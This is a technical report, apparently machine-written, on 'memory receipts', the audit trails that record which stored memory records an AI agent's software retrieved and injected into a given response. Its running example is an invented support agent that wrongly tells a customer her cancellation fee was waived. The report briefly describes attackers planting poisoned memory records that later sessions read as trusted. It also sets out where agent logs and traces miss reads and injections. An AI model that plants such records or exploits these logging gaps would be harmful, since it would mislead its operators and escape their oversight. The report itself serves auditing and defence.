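# Audit receipts for agent memory: reconstructing which stored records went into a response

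## What a memory receipt is and the question it answers

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model and other software to carry out tasks. Many agents store information outside the model and put some of it back into the model's input in later sessions. A memory receipt is a structured record, for one response, of which stored items the software fetched, which it put in the model's input and which it changed, along with for whom and on whose decision it did so. The software around the model, rather than the model itself, writes the entire receipt.

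An invented example, used throughout this report, shows why a memory receipt is useful. On 14 October, a customer of an internet provider, listed as C-204 in the company's files, asks its support agent about ending her contract. The agent tells her that the company has waived her cancellation fee. Nobody authorised this. The operator, the organisation that runs the agent and is responsible for it, now wants to know where the statement came from.

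The sentence on C-204's screen could have come from several places. The model may have made it up. C-204 may have mentioned a promised waiver earlier in the chat, and the agent repeated it. The agent may have misread a policy document about another tariff. Or the software may have supplied an item saved from an earlier session, perhaps one about a different customer. The sentence looks the same in every case, but if it came from memory, the faulty item is still in the store and can affect later responses.

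Inspecting the conversation of 14 October may therefore not be enough. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Always-On Agents* that most reasoning about agent safety assumes an agent that forgets everything between tasks. For such an agent, a designer only has to check that the prompt is clean and the tool calls are authorised. One of their counterexamples is a support agent that carries a case across many sessions and operators. An investigator may find nothing wrong in the conversation being inspected because the fault lies in a session weeks earlier.

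### How stored information gets into a response

Agent memory is information that an agent stores outside the model and can use in later sessions. Each stored item is a memory record. It has an identifier, a scope (the user, customer, project, agent or organisation for which it may be used), and a version number that changes when its content or scope changes. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) defines agent memory as "a compact record distilled from earlier interactions". Records are usually much shorter than the interactions they come from. A long chat about a contract may be stored as one line about a fee that leaves out who made a promise and the condition attached to it.

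Chen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, describe memory as a pipeline of writing, retrieving and responding. After each session the system writes information into the store. When a later request arrives, the system compares it with the stored pieces by means of embeddings (lists of numbers that stand for the meaning of a text), takes the closest few and puts them ahead of the rest of the model's input. In their experiments "the closest few" meant one, three or six pieces. For an investigation it helps to separate the search from the assembly of the input, because a record can drop out between the two. The steps for C-204 would then run as follows:

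1. An earlier session ends, and the software writes one or more records from it.
2. C-204 sends her message on 14 October. The software turns it into a search, and the store returns the best matches within the permitted scope.
3. The software assembles the model's input from standing instructions, the conversation so far and whichever of the returned records fit.
4. The model produces the response.
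5. The software writes again.

If the software saves the statement about the fee, a record of a waiver will be available in the next session and will appear to come from the company's own support service. The model can then treat what it made up as fact.

Products depart from this scheme in ways that matter for a receipt. In Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, a guide for developers, a memory store is a directory of text documents that the agent opens with the same file tools it uses for everything else, so no search has to take place. Letta's *Introduction to Stateful Agents* describes "memory blocks" that stay in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the head of the model's input, for as long as they are attached to the agent. Xu, Li and Xu (2026), in *Delivered, Not Used*, distinguish memory that the host program inserts on its own schedule from memory that the agent requests through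 a tool call. Their recordings also show that an agent often calls the model many times before it finishes, each time with a new input, so checking one response may require examining several inputs. There may have been five such calls between C-204's question and her answer, and a record may have entered at the third.

### Read, retrieved, injected, written

Four words describe what can happen to a record, and they need fixed meanings. A record counts as *read* when the store hands its content to some process, for any reason. It counts as *retrieved* when a search run for a particular request returns it. It counts as *injected* when the software places its text in the model's input for a particular response, and as *written* when a person or program creates, changes, merges or deletes it. In ordinary talk people use the first three almost interchangeably. None of the four implies any of the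 others, though, as some common situations show:

| Situation | Read | Retrieved | Injected | Written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A search returns a record with its text, and the software passes it to the model | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A search returns a record with its text, but the software drops it for lack of room | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A search returns only identifiers and scores | No | Yes | No | No |
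| The software loads a pinned record from the store into every input | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Record text from an earlier turn is still in the conversation | No | No | Yes | No |
| A background job merges two records overnight | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| The software saves a new record after a session | No | No | No | Yes |

Letta's attached memory blocks are pinned records, which reach the model every time without a search. An operator who logs only searches would miss them, and a pinned line about fee waivers would be a likely cause of the trouble with C-204. Letta's *Memory & dreaming* also describes a process like the overnight merge, in which background agents review recent conversations, consolidate what seems useful and update memory while the user does other work. Those reads and writes aren't part of any response, but they can change what the model receives for the next one.

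A search can also leave out a record that came close. In *MAP-Graph* (2026), a shared memory for groups of agents, the software removes the records that the asking agent may not see, ranks the rest by relevance multiplied by a trust score, and returns at most five. The sixth-ranked record is a candidate but is not returned. *Memory Is a Derivation* makes a similar distinction for writing to memory, where a program may propose a record for storage but the record counts as written only if the store admits it.

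The model may not receive all of an injected record. Xu and colleagues call an entry "clipped" when the input contains only its beginning, for example because of a length limit. Suppose the record "Cancellation fee waived if customer stays until March" is clipped to "Cancellation fee waived". The model has then received a false statement, even though the stored record is correct. An investigator who checks the store and finds no error would look for the fault in the wrong place.

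An injected record influences the response only if the response would have been different, or less likely, without it. When Xu and colleagues examined 8,000 recorded runs of coding agents with three memory systems, an AI judge classified 51% to 80% of the relevant entries delivered to the model as unused, depending on the system. *MemoSync* (2026), a memory tool for software developers, accounts for this by reporting a separate verdict on each injected item, which can be "no visible effect".

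### Transcript, trace, audit log and receipt

An operator faced with C-204's complaint will probably have some records already. The question is whether they are the right ones.

A chat transcript is the text that passed between the customer and the agent. The operator needs it to establish what the agent told C-204 and when, but it may not contain the memory text. Xu and colleagues recorded requests as they left for the model, and so captured memory that a host program inserts into the outgoing request without saving it in the conversation history. The session a record came from may also be missing. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that the company stores saved memories separately from chat history and that deleting a chat does not automatically delete a memory made from it, so a memory can remain after the only transcript that would explain it is gone.

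A debugging trace records the calls the software made during one run, their order, how long they took and which of them failed. Engineers use traces to find out why a run was slow or broke down, and a sample of runs is enough for that. The documentation of OpenTelemetry, a widely used open-source standard for collecting traces, gives 5% as an example of a sampling rate. At that rate, there is a 95% chance that the response of 14 October has no trace. The usual method selects traces by their identifiers, regardless of what happens in the run. Another method decides after looking at most or all of the trace, but it would hardly help here, because a run that ends in a polite false statement looks like a success.

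Where a trace exists, it may well contain the memory events, mixed in with everything else. In Anthropic's memory stores, for example, every change to a memory creates an immutable version, which preserves the history of writes. But the agent's reads appear in the event stream as ordinary uses of whichever file tool accessed the memory directory. Someone can pick them out afterwards, but this takes work and has to be done correctly for each response in question.

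The glossary published by NIST, the US standards agency, defines an *audit log* as "a chronological record of system activities", including accesses to the system and operations in a given period. From an audit log, the operator could learn that the support service queried the memory store on 14 October and that an employee had edited a record the week before. But unless someone designed the log to do so, it would not connect either event to the sentence that C-204 read. An *audit trail*, as NIST defines it, is closer to what she and the operator need because it lets someone reconstruct the sequence of activities leading to a specific event, from inception to result.

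A memory receipt is an audit trail for the memory behind a single response. It shows which memory records, in which versions, the software put into the model's input for that response, and how each one got there. The operator keeps receipts in the audit log, which for this purpose should be a protected, append-only store, meaning that programs can add entries but cannot alter old ones.

If the receipt for 14 October lists a record about a fee waiver, the operator can open that record as the model received it, see where it came from and decide what to do about it. If the receipt lists nothing about fees, the operator can stop investigating injected memory and look at the model, the policy documents and C-204's own messages. Finding no such record is as useful as finding one, but only if the software makes a receipt for every response, including those for which it used no memory, so that the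 operator can tell an empty receipt from a missing one.

Some systems already produce parts of a memory receipt. *MutMem* (2026), a research system, issues a signed receipt each time it recalls memories. The receipt covers their order, their identifiers and a hash of each one's content (a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes), and it has a defined form for an empty result. This records what the store returned, but a memory receipt must also record what the software then placed in the model's input. *MAP-Graph* keeps separate records of who wrote a memory and who read it, and attaches the retrieval scores to the read record.

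Consumer products offer a more limited record. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) announcement introduced "memory sources", which show ChatGPT users some of the saved memories and past chats behind a personalised answer and let them correct or delete outdated ones. OpenAI acknowledges that the list may not include every factor that shaped an answer, and that it may show some of the most relevant past chats rather than all those ChatGPT searched and referenced. This is a reasonable design for a user who wants to fix a stale preference, but it would not be enough for the operator in the fee case, because the absence of a fee record from the list would not prove that the answer didn't draw on one.

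### What happened in the run, and what supports the claim

Which record put the waiver into the model's input is a separate question from whether C-204 is entitled to the waiver. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on tracing agents, uses separate terms for the two inquiries. *Execution provenance* is a structured account of the documents, memory items, tool calls and messages in a run, and of the relations among them, such as which step used which item. *Evidence tracing* is a view of that account that keeps the relations that bear on whether a claim holds up: what supports the claim, what contradicts or invalidates it, and what content it derives from.

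Influence and support can each occur without the other. A tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it, and Wang and colleagues note that "a false memory item can cause an action while supporting nothing". In C-204's case, a record that wrongly says "fee waived" would completely explain the agent's statement but give her no claim to the waiver, at least none that rests on an authorisation. Wang and colleagues treat support as a matter of comparing contents, so a document can also support a claim even though the agent never had access to it. For example, the operator might discover a forgotten retention offer under which C-204 really was due a waiver. The agent's statement would then be correct, but the operator would still not know why the agent made it.

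They add that quite different runs can have the same support view, so nobody can reconstruct a run by checking its claims against evidence. An organisation that checks its agent's answers against company policy, however carefully, will catch the unauthorised waiver but will not learn which record to remove. A memory receipt is part of execution provenance. It records what the software can log as it happens, such as which records a model call received. Whether the answer depended on a record has to be inferred, by running the case again without that record or using a comparable test.

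Staff who must correct the wrong answer can use the receipt to find the record and any copies made from it. The copies matter because Chen and colleagues could still recover planted secrets from summaries in about 20% of cases after deleting only the original text. Security staff need receipts to trace a poisoned record, one that an attacker has slipped into the store, to every response it went into, because Anthropic warns that later sessions read such planted content "as trusted memory". Whoever has to answer C-204, or a regulator who takes up her complaint, needs a receipt made at the time of the response, because the store may have changed by the time the letter arrives.

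## What a receipt must contain

A receipt for C-204's response could look like the two tables below. One describes the whole response, and the other has a row for each memory record the software considered. All values are made up.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Receipt format | Version 3 |
| Response | resp-5518 |
| Request and conversation | req-7730, conv-2209 |
| Requester | Customer C-204, through the support agent |
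| Times on 14 October (UTC) | Search 10:42:07.318; input to model 10:42:07.655; response 10:42:10.204 |
| Model calls | 1 |
| Model | Requested: support-large. Served: support-large, build 0930. Temperature 0.2 |
| Configuration | Standing instructions version 41, memory settings version 12 |
| Search | "cost of ending contract early", store "support", best 8 matches |
| Scope filter | C-204's own records and records for all customers |
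| Length limit | 600 tokens (word pieces) for retrieved records |
| Staff overrides | None |
| Counts | 8 retrieved, less 2 for scope and 1 for length, leaves 5 injected; with 1 pinned record, 6 in the input |
| Clipped records | None |
| Records written | None by the time of the response |

| Record | Scope | Source session | Operator decision | Search rank | Outcome | Place in input | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
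| m-004, version 9 | All customers | None (staff wrote it) | d-11, approval | None | Injected (pinned) | 1 | e17b… |
| m-291, version 1 | C-204 | s-1840 | None | 1 | Injected | 2 | 40da… |
| m-317, version 2 | All customers | s-1702 | d-52, approval | 2 | Injected | 3 | 9c41… |
| m-120, version 4 | C-204 | s-0966 | None | 3 | Injected | 4 | b2f8… |
| m-266, version 1 | C-118 | s-1702 | None | 4 | Scope filter removed it | None | 7d05… |
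| m-342, version 1 | C-204 | s-1911 | None | 5 | Injected | 5 | 13ce… |
| m-198, version 3 | All customers | s-1204 | d-35, approval | 6 | Injected | 6 | f69a… |
| m-275, version 1 | C-377 | s-1688 | None | 7 | Scope filter removed it | None | 58b3… |
| m-083, version 2 | C-204 | s-0541 | None | 8 | Length limit cut it | None | a420… |

In this company, the store returns the eight best matches from the support department's memory. The agent's software then limits C-204's session to her own records and those for all customers. Of the six records that reached the model, one, version 2 of m-317, mentions a waived cancellation fee.

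Wang and colleagues distinguish the things in a run, such as memory items, from the events, such as memory accesses. A receipt has to cover both. A list of six record numbers would identify the records but not how each one got into the input. Most of the fields above supply that information.

### Response, request and time

The response identifier connects the receipt to the sentence on C-204's screen. Without it, the operator can't tell which of the receipts from 14 October belongs to the complaint, especially if several customers asked about cancellation in the same minute. The request identifier is needed when, for example, the first attempt times out and the software tries again, so that one message from C-204 produces two responses. She sees only one of them, and the two attempts may have received different records.

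OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, a registry of standard field names for AI software, has one identifier for a completion (a single model output) and another for the conversation. Neither quite fits a response that takes an agent several model calls to produce. In OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, each model call has its own entry, and a call may end in a request to use a tool rather than in an answer. The software should therefore issue its own identifier for the response that the customer reads, and list the model calls under it. C-204's response took one call, but the receipt for a response that took five would need five lists of injected records.

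A receipt must include clock times as well as version numbers. A version identifies a record's text, but many things that affect a response have no version, such as an outage or a promotion that ended at midnight. Without times, the operator can't match the receipt to other logs or tell which of these applied. The receipt needs separate times for the search and for sending the input to the model. The search ran 337 milliseconds before the input was sent, and an edit to m-317 in that interval would have changed the store without changing what the model received.

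### Record, version and scope

Without the record identifier, the operator doesn't know which item to correct. Searching the store for "fee waived" might turn up several records, and correcting the wrong one would leave the fault in place. A missing identifier can also change the meaning of a log entry. Latitude's *Memory tracing*, a guide to a commercial monitoring product, lists a delete operation that wipes the whole store if no record identifier is given. If the tracing code omits the identifier when a single record is deleted, the log entry looks as if the whole store was wiped.

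The version number shows what the record contained at the time and which customers it applied to. Version 1 of m-317 applied only to customer C-118, while version 2 applies to all customers. If the receipt had no version number, an employee who opened m-317 in November might find version 5, with corrected text, and wrongly conclude that memory had nothing to do with the complaint.

A receipt needs both the record's scope and the requester's, because the filter compares them. If a receipt shows that a record belongs to C-118 but not who made the request, a reader can't tell whether one customer's information reached another. Both scopes should be the values the filter used, since someone may change a record's scope afterwards.

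It is safer for logging code to take the scope from the memory call than to infer it. In *feat(crewai): Add GenAI memory operation tracing for unified memory system*, nagkumar91 (2026) proposed a code change for CrewAI, a framework for building agents, that inferred each operation's scope from an internal field of the memory object. An automated reviewer objected that the field doesn't exist and recommended taking the scope from the call's arguments. The code also labelled every save as a "merge", whatever the memory system had actually done. The reviewer advised omitting the label if the code could not determine the true value.

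The same advice applies to receipts, because an operator will look elsewhere if a field is empty but may stop looking if it holds a plausible wrong value. Wang and colleagues use the term *provenance origin* for how a record of a run came about. A receipt could mark each field as either copied from the running software or inferred.

### Query path and rejected candidates

The query path consists of the steps from a request to the injected records: the search text, the store, the filters, the ranking and the cuts. Without it, the operator can see that m-317 was injected but not why. The search text might have misstated C-204's question, in which case many other customers could be getting irrelevant records too. Alternatively, the search might have worked as intended and the record itself might have been at fault.

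A stored record can go through many steps before it reaches a response. *Agent memory on Elasticsearch* (Schwartz, 2026) describes a memory system with hybrid retrieval (typically a keyword search alongside a search by meaning), a formula that fuses the rankings, and a reranker that reorders the results. The system also has rules for superseded and ageing records, and it isolates each user's memory. A record can drop out or move up the ranking at almost any of these steps.

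A receipt should keep each record's rank from every stage, or at least name the stage at which a record dropped out, because the final ranking doesn't show how a record got its place. In reciprocal rank fusion, for example, a record scores 1/(*k* + rank) in each list where it appears, and the software adds these scores up. The constant *k* is often 60. A record that comes first in the keyword search and twelfth in the search by meaning scores 1/61 + 1/72, or about 0.0303. A record that comes third in both scores 2/63, or about 0.0317, and ranks higher. An operator who has only the fused ranking can't see that the lower record came first in the keyword search.

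A receipt should also list the records that the software dropped, even though their text never reached the model. The software cut m-083, which is about C-204 herself, for lack of room. If m-083 contains the terms of her contract, including the fee, then the model lacked the information that contradicted m-317. An operator who saw only the six injected records on the receipt might conclude that the store held nothing better, and might correct m-317 without changing the length limit that excluded m-083.

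The two records that the scope filter removed serve as evidence about the filter. Had the receipt left them out, a filter that correctly stopped two records would look the same as a filter that never ran. (They also disclose, to anyone who can read C-204's receipt, that the company holds records about C-118 and C-377.)

Rejected candidates also matter when someone repeats the run without m-317 to see whether the answer changes. Removing m-317 frees some of the 600 tokens, so m-083 may now fit. The new input would then differ from the old one in two ways, and either could change the answer. An operator can guard against this only by knowing that m-083 was the next candidate.

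A receipt can't list a record that the search never returned. Schwartz's system isolates users through document-level security, so the store itself hides documents from anyone who lacks permission to see them. Since the search doesn't return hidden records, the software can log only the rule that applied. Relevant records that the search simply misses leave no entry either. Schwartz reports a recall of 0.89 at ten results over 168 questions, so about one in nine relevant records did not make the first ten. To investigate such a miss, the operator has to rerun the search with the same settings but a higher limit, on a copy of the store as it was at the time.

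### Source session and operator decisions

The source session is the earlier conversation or run from which a record was made. For m-317 it is s-1702, a September session with customer C-118. The scope filter followed its rule on 14 October, because version 2 was open to all customers, but the content came from another customer's conversation. The removed record m-266 also came from s-1702. Without this field, the operator could correct m-317 without thinking to check what else the software had saved from that session. A record that a background job merged from several others needs a list of source sessions.

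Latitude's *Memory* describes a working version of such links. For each record, the product shows every change with the session that made it, and every read with the search text that matched the record. An employee can send a colleague a link to the change that corrupted a record.

Operator decisions are human acts on memory, such as approving, editing, quarantining or deleting a record, or overriding a filter. Decision d-52, for example, is an employee's approval of m-317, version 2, on 7 October. If the receipt omitted it, nobody could tell whether the software had spread the record on its own or a person had approved it. The answer determines whether the remedy is to change the program, or to talk with the employee or improve the approval screen.

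The receipt should show the decisions in force when the response was generated, not those in force when someone reads the receipt. If the company withdraws the approval on 15 October, the receipt for a response on the 14th should still show the approval. If an employee had quarantined m-317 on 13 October, and the receipt showed that record in the input on the 14th, a reader could tell that the software had failed to enforce the quarantine.

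### Place in the input, model and configuration

An operator who knows which records were used but not where they appeared can't rebuild the input. A record's position also shows what surrounded it, which matters because a model may treat a sentence in its standing instructions differently from the same sentence in the middle of a chat. OpenTelemetry's registry puts system instructions in a separate field from the chat history when the model's interface accepts them separately, so someone who saves only the messages field may lose every pinned record. The registry also allows tracing software to filter or truncate the messages, so a saved input can be shorter than the real one.

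If a record was clipped, the receipt needs to state how many of its characters the model received. An entry of "23 of 53 characters" would show that the model received "Cancellation fee waived" without the condition that followed.

A receipt needs to record both the model requested and the model that responded, because a request may give only a general model name and leave the provider to choose the build. OpenTelemetry has separate fields for the two. According to OpenTelemetry, the provider's name may be wrong, since different providers accept requests in the same format and some pass them on to others. Without a record of the model that responded, the operator can't tell whether the fault began with a model update or whether a test repeated today would use the same model.

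Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, adds that generation settings matter because the same request can produce different outputs. These settings include temperature, which controls how much the output varies, and the seed, a number used to fix the random choices. According to OpenTelemetry's registry, using the same seed only makes the same result more likely. Even a complete configuration doesn't guarantee that the agent will repeat its statement to C-204.

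A receipt must also contain the memory settings, including the limit of eight matches, the 600-token limit and the model that produces the embeddings. If the embedding model changes, the same question can retrieve different records from an unchanged store.

The receipt's format also needs a version number. Wang recommends that teams treat the fields they emit as a versioned interface, since the standard names are still changing. Without a version number, an empty "operator decision" field in an old receipt could mean that there was no decision or that the software didn't yet record decisions.

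### Reference, hash or full copy

The remaining choice is how much of the content to keep in the receipt. A *reference* gives the record's identifier and version and leaves the text in the memory store. A *cryptographic hash* adds a fingerprint of the text, usually 32 bytes long. A *full copy* puts the text in the receipt, either record by record or as part of the entire model input.

Suppose the agent gives one million responses a day with six injected records each, and one reference takes 200 bytes. This is enough for the fields in the second table above, including a hash. The daily total is then

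1,000,000 × 6 × 200 bytes = 1.2 GB.

If the operator instead saves each full input, at 20 kB, the total is

1,000,000 × 20 kB = 20 GB.

Over a year this comes to 438 GB of references or 7.3 TB of inputs. Logging three rejected candidates per response raises the references from 1.2 to 1.8 GB a day. The gap widens for agents that make many model calls. Five calls per response, each with its own 20 kB input, would fill 100 GB a day unless the software stored the repeated parts only once. Even so, a year of inputs at one call per response fits on one large hard disk, so storage cost alone is a weak reason not to keep copies. A better basis for the choice is what the operator can still prove after someone has edited or deleted the record.

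| The receipt keeps | After an edit to m-317 | After the deletion of m-317 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference only | The operator can show that version 2 went in, and can read it if the store keeps old versions | The operator can show that m-317 went in, but not what it contained |
| Reference and hash | The operator can also check whether a surviving text is the text that went in | The operator can check a text from a backup or an export; without one, the hash can only confirm or rule out a guess |
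| Reference and full copy | The operator can read the text in the receipt | The operator can still read the text, so the deleted information lives on in the receipt |

All of this assumes that nobody has tampered with the receipt. A reference also relies on a record's version changing whenever its text does. If a programmer edits the text of m-317 directly in the database and leaves the version at 2, the reference leads to the new text with no sign of the change, but a hash of the original text would no longer match.

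If two hashes match, the texts are, for practical purposes, identical. A mismatch doesn't show how the texts differ, since even one extra space changes a hash completely. The software should hash both the stored record and the exact text it placed in the input, because a record shortened before use would otherwise look forged. Hashing doesn't reliably conceal short, predictable text, because anyone who obtains the hash can try likely sentences until one matches.

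A receipt needs references to memory records even if it includes a full copy of the input. If the operator finds the words "cancellation fee waived" in 20 kB of saved input, the text alone doesn't show whether they came from a memory record, whose session the record came from, or who approved it.

To keep the text using less storage, the operator can store each version of a record once, in a history that nobody can overwrite, and have each receipt refer to the versions it used. If people and programs change 50,000 records a day at 500 bytes each, the history grows by 25 MB a day, however many responses use the records. Latitude works roughly this way, saving the full new text at every write. With content capture off, it still notes that a change took place but displays "Content not captured" in place of the text.

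Latitude builds its versions from trace entries and orders them by when each write finished. If a program reports only the part of a record that it changed, Latitude treats the rest as deleted. Version numbers that the memory store itself assigns are safer, because they don't depend on a second program reporting each write correctly.

For most operators, the best default seems to be to put a reference and a hash for each record on every receipt and to keep a protected version history. Full inputs are worth adding where a wrong answer could do serious harm, or temporarily while someone investigates a fault. For C-204, the default would be enough to show that version 2 of m-317 went into the response and to recover its text, as long as the history still holds that version.

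### What the OpenTelemetry conventions cover

Operators can take some of their field names from OpenTelemetry, which publishes *semantic conventions*, shared names and definitions that let one company's tools read another's traces. OpenTelemetry calls the entry for a single step a *span* and the fields on it *attributes*.

The attributes for memory operations were still changing in early 2026. In *feat*, a draft code change to add tracing for the memory product Mem0, nagkumar91 (2026) reports that reviewers had cut the proposal to five core attributes. Latitude's documentation gives a later set, which it describes as the standard one. The table compares the two. "Opt-in" means that the software omits the attribute unless someone switches it on, and "conditionally required" means that it must include the attribute in certain circumstances.

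| Purpose | Early 2026 proposal, from nagkumar91 | Later form, from Latitude |
|---|---|---|
| Which store | `gen_ai.memory.store.id`, conditionally required | Same name |
| Which record | `gen_ai.memory.record.id`, conditionally required | Same name |
| Content | `gen_ai.memory.record.content`, opt-in | `gen_ai.memory.records`, opt-in: a list with each record's identifier and content, and optionally its score and other metadata |
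| Search text | `gen_ai.memory.query.text`, opt-in | Same name, opt-in |
| Number of records | `gen_ai.memory.search.result.count`, opt-in | `gen_ai.memory.record.count`, for records returned or affected |

The reviewers cut several things that a receipt needs. The scope, conversation identifier, agent identifier, store name, similarity threshold and expiry date were moved to a follow-up proposal. The attributes for a memory's type and importance had already been removed.

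OpenTelemetry has since moved its conventions for generative AI to their own repository, as OpenTelemetry's *Moved* announces. According to Wang, the move happened in June 2026, and the conventions now cover memory operations as well as model calls, retrieval and tool use. On 21 August they still had the status "Development" and no official release. Latitude lists seven memory operations: creating, updating, upserting (updating a record or creating it if it doesn't exist), deleting and searching for records, and creating and deleting stores.

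None of these seven is an injection. A search span for C-204's request could list all eight retrieved records with their scores, but it would look the same whether the software then passed on all eight or none. The pinned record m-004 might not appear at all. In the draft for Mem0, a call that fetches every record is logged as a "search". This leaves an entry, but makes it harder to tell records that matched a question from records that the software simply loaded.

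The boundary between memory and other material is also uncertain. In an earlier step of the same draft, nagkumar91 corrected code that had labelled every search through LangChain, a widely used agent framework, as a memory search. The LangChain component used for these searches also searches ordinary documents, so the corrected code applied the memory label only when a search's metadata identified it as a memory search. A memory search without that metadata would be labelled as a document retrieval, and anyone who collected only the memory spans would miss it.

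Latitude's attributes include no fields for a record's version, its source session or the operator decisions in force. They cover scope only indirectly, through the advice to give each user a separate store named "user/" plus an identifier, for example. This works for private records but not for m-317, which is in a shared store where some records are for everyone and others are for a single customer.

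The missing conversation identifier is easier to recover, because the memory span can share a trace with a model-call span that carries the identifier. The link fails if the program emits the memory span outside the code that wraps the interaction, which Latitude lists as a common mistake. It also fails if the operator keeps only a sample of traces.

More software is beginning to produce such traces. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* that Anthropic added OpenTelemetry export for its API, managed agents and developer kits in October. Operators who rely on such an export should check which memory attributes appear in a real trace. Latitude, for example, requires only the operation name and files spans without a store identifier under "(unattributed)".

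Wang advises adding custom fields alongside the standard ones rather than replacing them. In C-204's receipt, the standard fields could hold the store, the record identifiers, the search text, the conversation and the two model names. The operator would have to define custom fields for version, scope, source session, operator decision, outcome and place in the input, and write the code that fills them in.

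## Where to capture reads and injections

The code that fills in a receipt has to run somewhere between the stored records and the model, and its position determines which fields it can fill. It can run in the database that holds the records, in the memory library that an agent's programmers call to save and search records, in a proxy (a separate program that passes requests and answers between the agent and the store), or in the code that assembles the model's input. Only the assembly code can record an injection, but it misses some reads that the other three can catch.

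| Capture point | Read | Retrieved | Injected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database | Yes, whichever program asks | Yes, if the search runs inside the database | No |
| Memory library | Only reads made through the library | Yes, with any filtering and ranking that the library does | No |
| Proxy in front of the store | Only reads that pass through the proxy | Yes, if the proxy keeps the answers as well as the requests | No |
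| Code that assembles the input | Only for records that reach this code | Only for records that reach this code | Yes |

A database log covers the most programs, including the overnight job that merges records and the database tool an employee used to open m-317. It doesn't show what the agent's software did with the results, such as applying the scope filter and the length limit in C-204's case. It might not show that the request concerned C-204 either, because an agent often connects to the database under one account for all customers. Many databases log only the query, not the rows it returned, and the same query may return different rows a week later.

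The memory library can record the search text, filters and ranking if it handles them itself, but a maintenance script with its own database connection would bypass it. The library also can't record what the agent does with the results. For example, the graph database company Neo4j publishes an agent memory library that lets a program request context with a question such as "what does the user need?" The library returns the context, and the program decides what to send to the model.

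A proxy requires few changes to the agents, which helps when several teams' agents share a store. Classmethod's *A connector type was added to the HTTP target of AgentCore Gateway* describes one from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. The gateway can sit in front of AWS's memory service and pass on 12 operations, including the search for memory records. Its standard log would not be enough for a receipt, because the entries that AWS's *Understanding Gateway CloudTrail Events* describes show "REDACTED" in place of the contents of requests and responses. An operator who builds a proxy can keep those contents, but must close every direct route to the store, because a read that bypasses the proxy leaves no entry in the proxy's log.

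### Why only the assembly code can record an injection

The code that assembles the model's input is the only place that has both a record's identity and the exact text going to the model. Before assembly, it is uncertain which records will be included. A log in the database, the library or the proxy would list both m-317 and m-083 as returned, but would not show that only m-317 reached the model. After assembly, the text no longer carries identifiers or version numbers.

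An investigator can also work backwards from a saved copy of the outgoing request. According to Letta's *Trace*, the trace of each step holds the full request to the model provider and the full reply, along with the agent, the run and the type of call. The saved request is better evidence of what the model received than any list of records, because it is captured after all the filtering and clipping. But the documented fields include no memory-record identifiers, so an investigator would have to match the text against the store. This works for a long and unusual record, but fails if two records contain the same sentence or if a program reworded the record before the request was sent.

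The saved request may also be missing. According to an OpenTelemetry guide by Greptime (2026), a database vendor, the tracing code for OpenAI's models captures prompts and answers only if someone enables content capture.

A reliable way to record injections has four steps:

1. The library returns each record as a separate item with its identifier, version and scope, rather than one finished block of text.
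2. The assembly code keeps the items separate until it joins them. As it does so, it notes each one's place, how many characters went in, and a hash of those characters.
3. After the last step that can shorten or reword anything, the software hashes the whole input and puts this hash in the receipt.
4. The code that sends the request hashes what it is about to send.

If the hashes from steps 3 and 4 differ, the input changed after assembly, and the receipt's list of injected records may be wrong. Both hashes have to cover the same part of the request because the sending code may add fields.

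An operator who rents a hosted agent may have no access to the code that assembles the model's context. The receipt can then be no more complete or accurate than the provider's trace, so the trace is worth checking before signing a contract.

### Neo4j's read audit

Some libraries leave it to the developer to decide which reads deserve a log entry. Neo4j's *Privacy and audit* documents a function, `record_read_audit`, for a developer to call alongside each sensitive read. Neo4j's examples of such reads are preference lookups, exports and queries across tenants (customers whose data share one system). Each call adds an entry to the graph database with these fields:

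| Field | Content | Value in Neo4j's example |
|---|---|---|
| Kind | Type of read | `preference.read` |
| Query | Description of what the program asked for | The name of the lookup function and the user's email address |
| User | Identifier of the user; if present, the database also links the user to the entry | The user's email address |
| Result count | Number of items returned | The length of the list of preferences |
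| Metadata | Anything the developer wants to add | The web address path and a request identifier |
| Time | When the database recorded the entry | Set automatically |

The library doesn't intercept reads automatically. Neo4j explains that doing so "would multiply database traffic by 2x" and would record reads irrelevant to the agent.

The objection about traffic is fair if every read causes a write to the same database. A receipt avoids most of these writes because the program can collect events as it runs and store them together once per response. The objection about unimportant reads is harder to accept. A routine search of the support department's memory returned m-317, and few developers would have marked that search as sensitive. It became important when C-204 complained, and by then it was too late to add the call.

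Explicit calls also depend on the developer getting them right. The developer supplies the kind, the query and the count, so a line of code copied from another function could describe the wrong read. If the developer forgets the call, or the program crashes between the read and the call, nothing shows that an entry is missing. Neo4j's hosted memory service doesn't offer the function, so an operator who moves there from their own database needs a replacement.

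Even a correct entry would not identify m-317, because C-204's search would have a result count of eight whether or not m-317 was among the eight records. Two searches a day apart could have the same text and count but return entirely different records. A developer can fix this by putting the identifiers and versions of the returned records in the metadata field. The request identifier in Neo4j's example is also worth copying because it connects the read to a particular request.

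### What memory services log on a read

Hosted memory services log reads in varying detail, and none of the three below documents a list of the records that went into a response.

| Service | What it records for a read | What a receipt would still need |
|---|---|---|
| AWS's AgentCore Memory | Store, namespace (a subdivision of the store) and error flags | Search text, record identifiers and versions, session, injection |
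| Google's Memory Bank | Operation, caller, time and, where applicable, the number of items returned | Dependable record identifiers, versions, injection |
| Letta | The full model request and reply for each step | The records behind the text |

AWS produces only metrics by default, such as the number of calls, errors and delays. Spans require the developer to add tracing to the agent's code, according to AWS's *AgentCore generate memory observability data*. The span for creating an event in memory includes the session and the actor, but the span for a search includes neither, so an operator has to look elsewhere in the trace to find whose conversation the search served. AWS lists no span for GetMemoryRecord, one of the operations the gateway passes on, so an agent that fetches a record by its identifier may leave no span.

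The missing search text is available in the agent's own code. Requests to AWS's *RetrieveMemoryRecords* have fields for the search text, the namespace and the number of matches wanted. A developer can log these, and the records that come back, where the agent makes the call.

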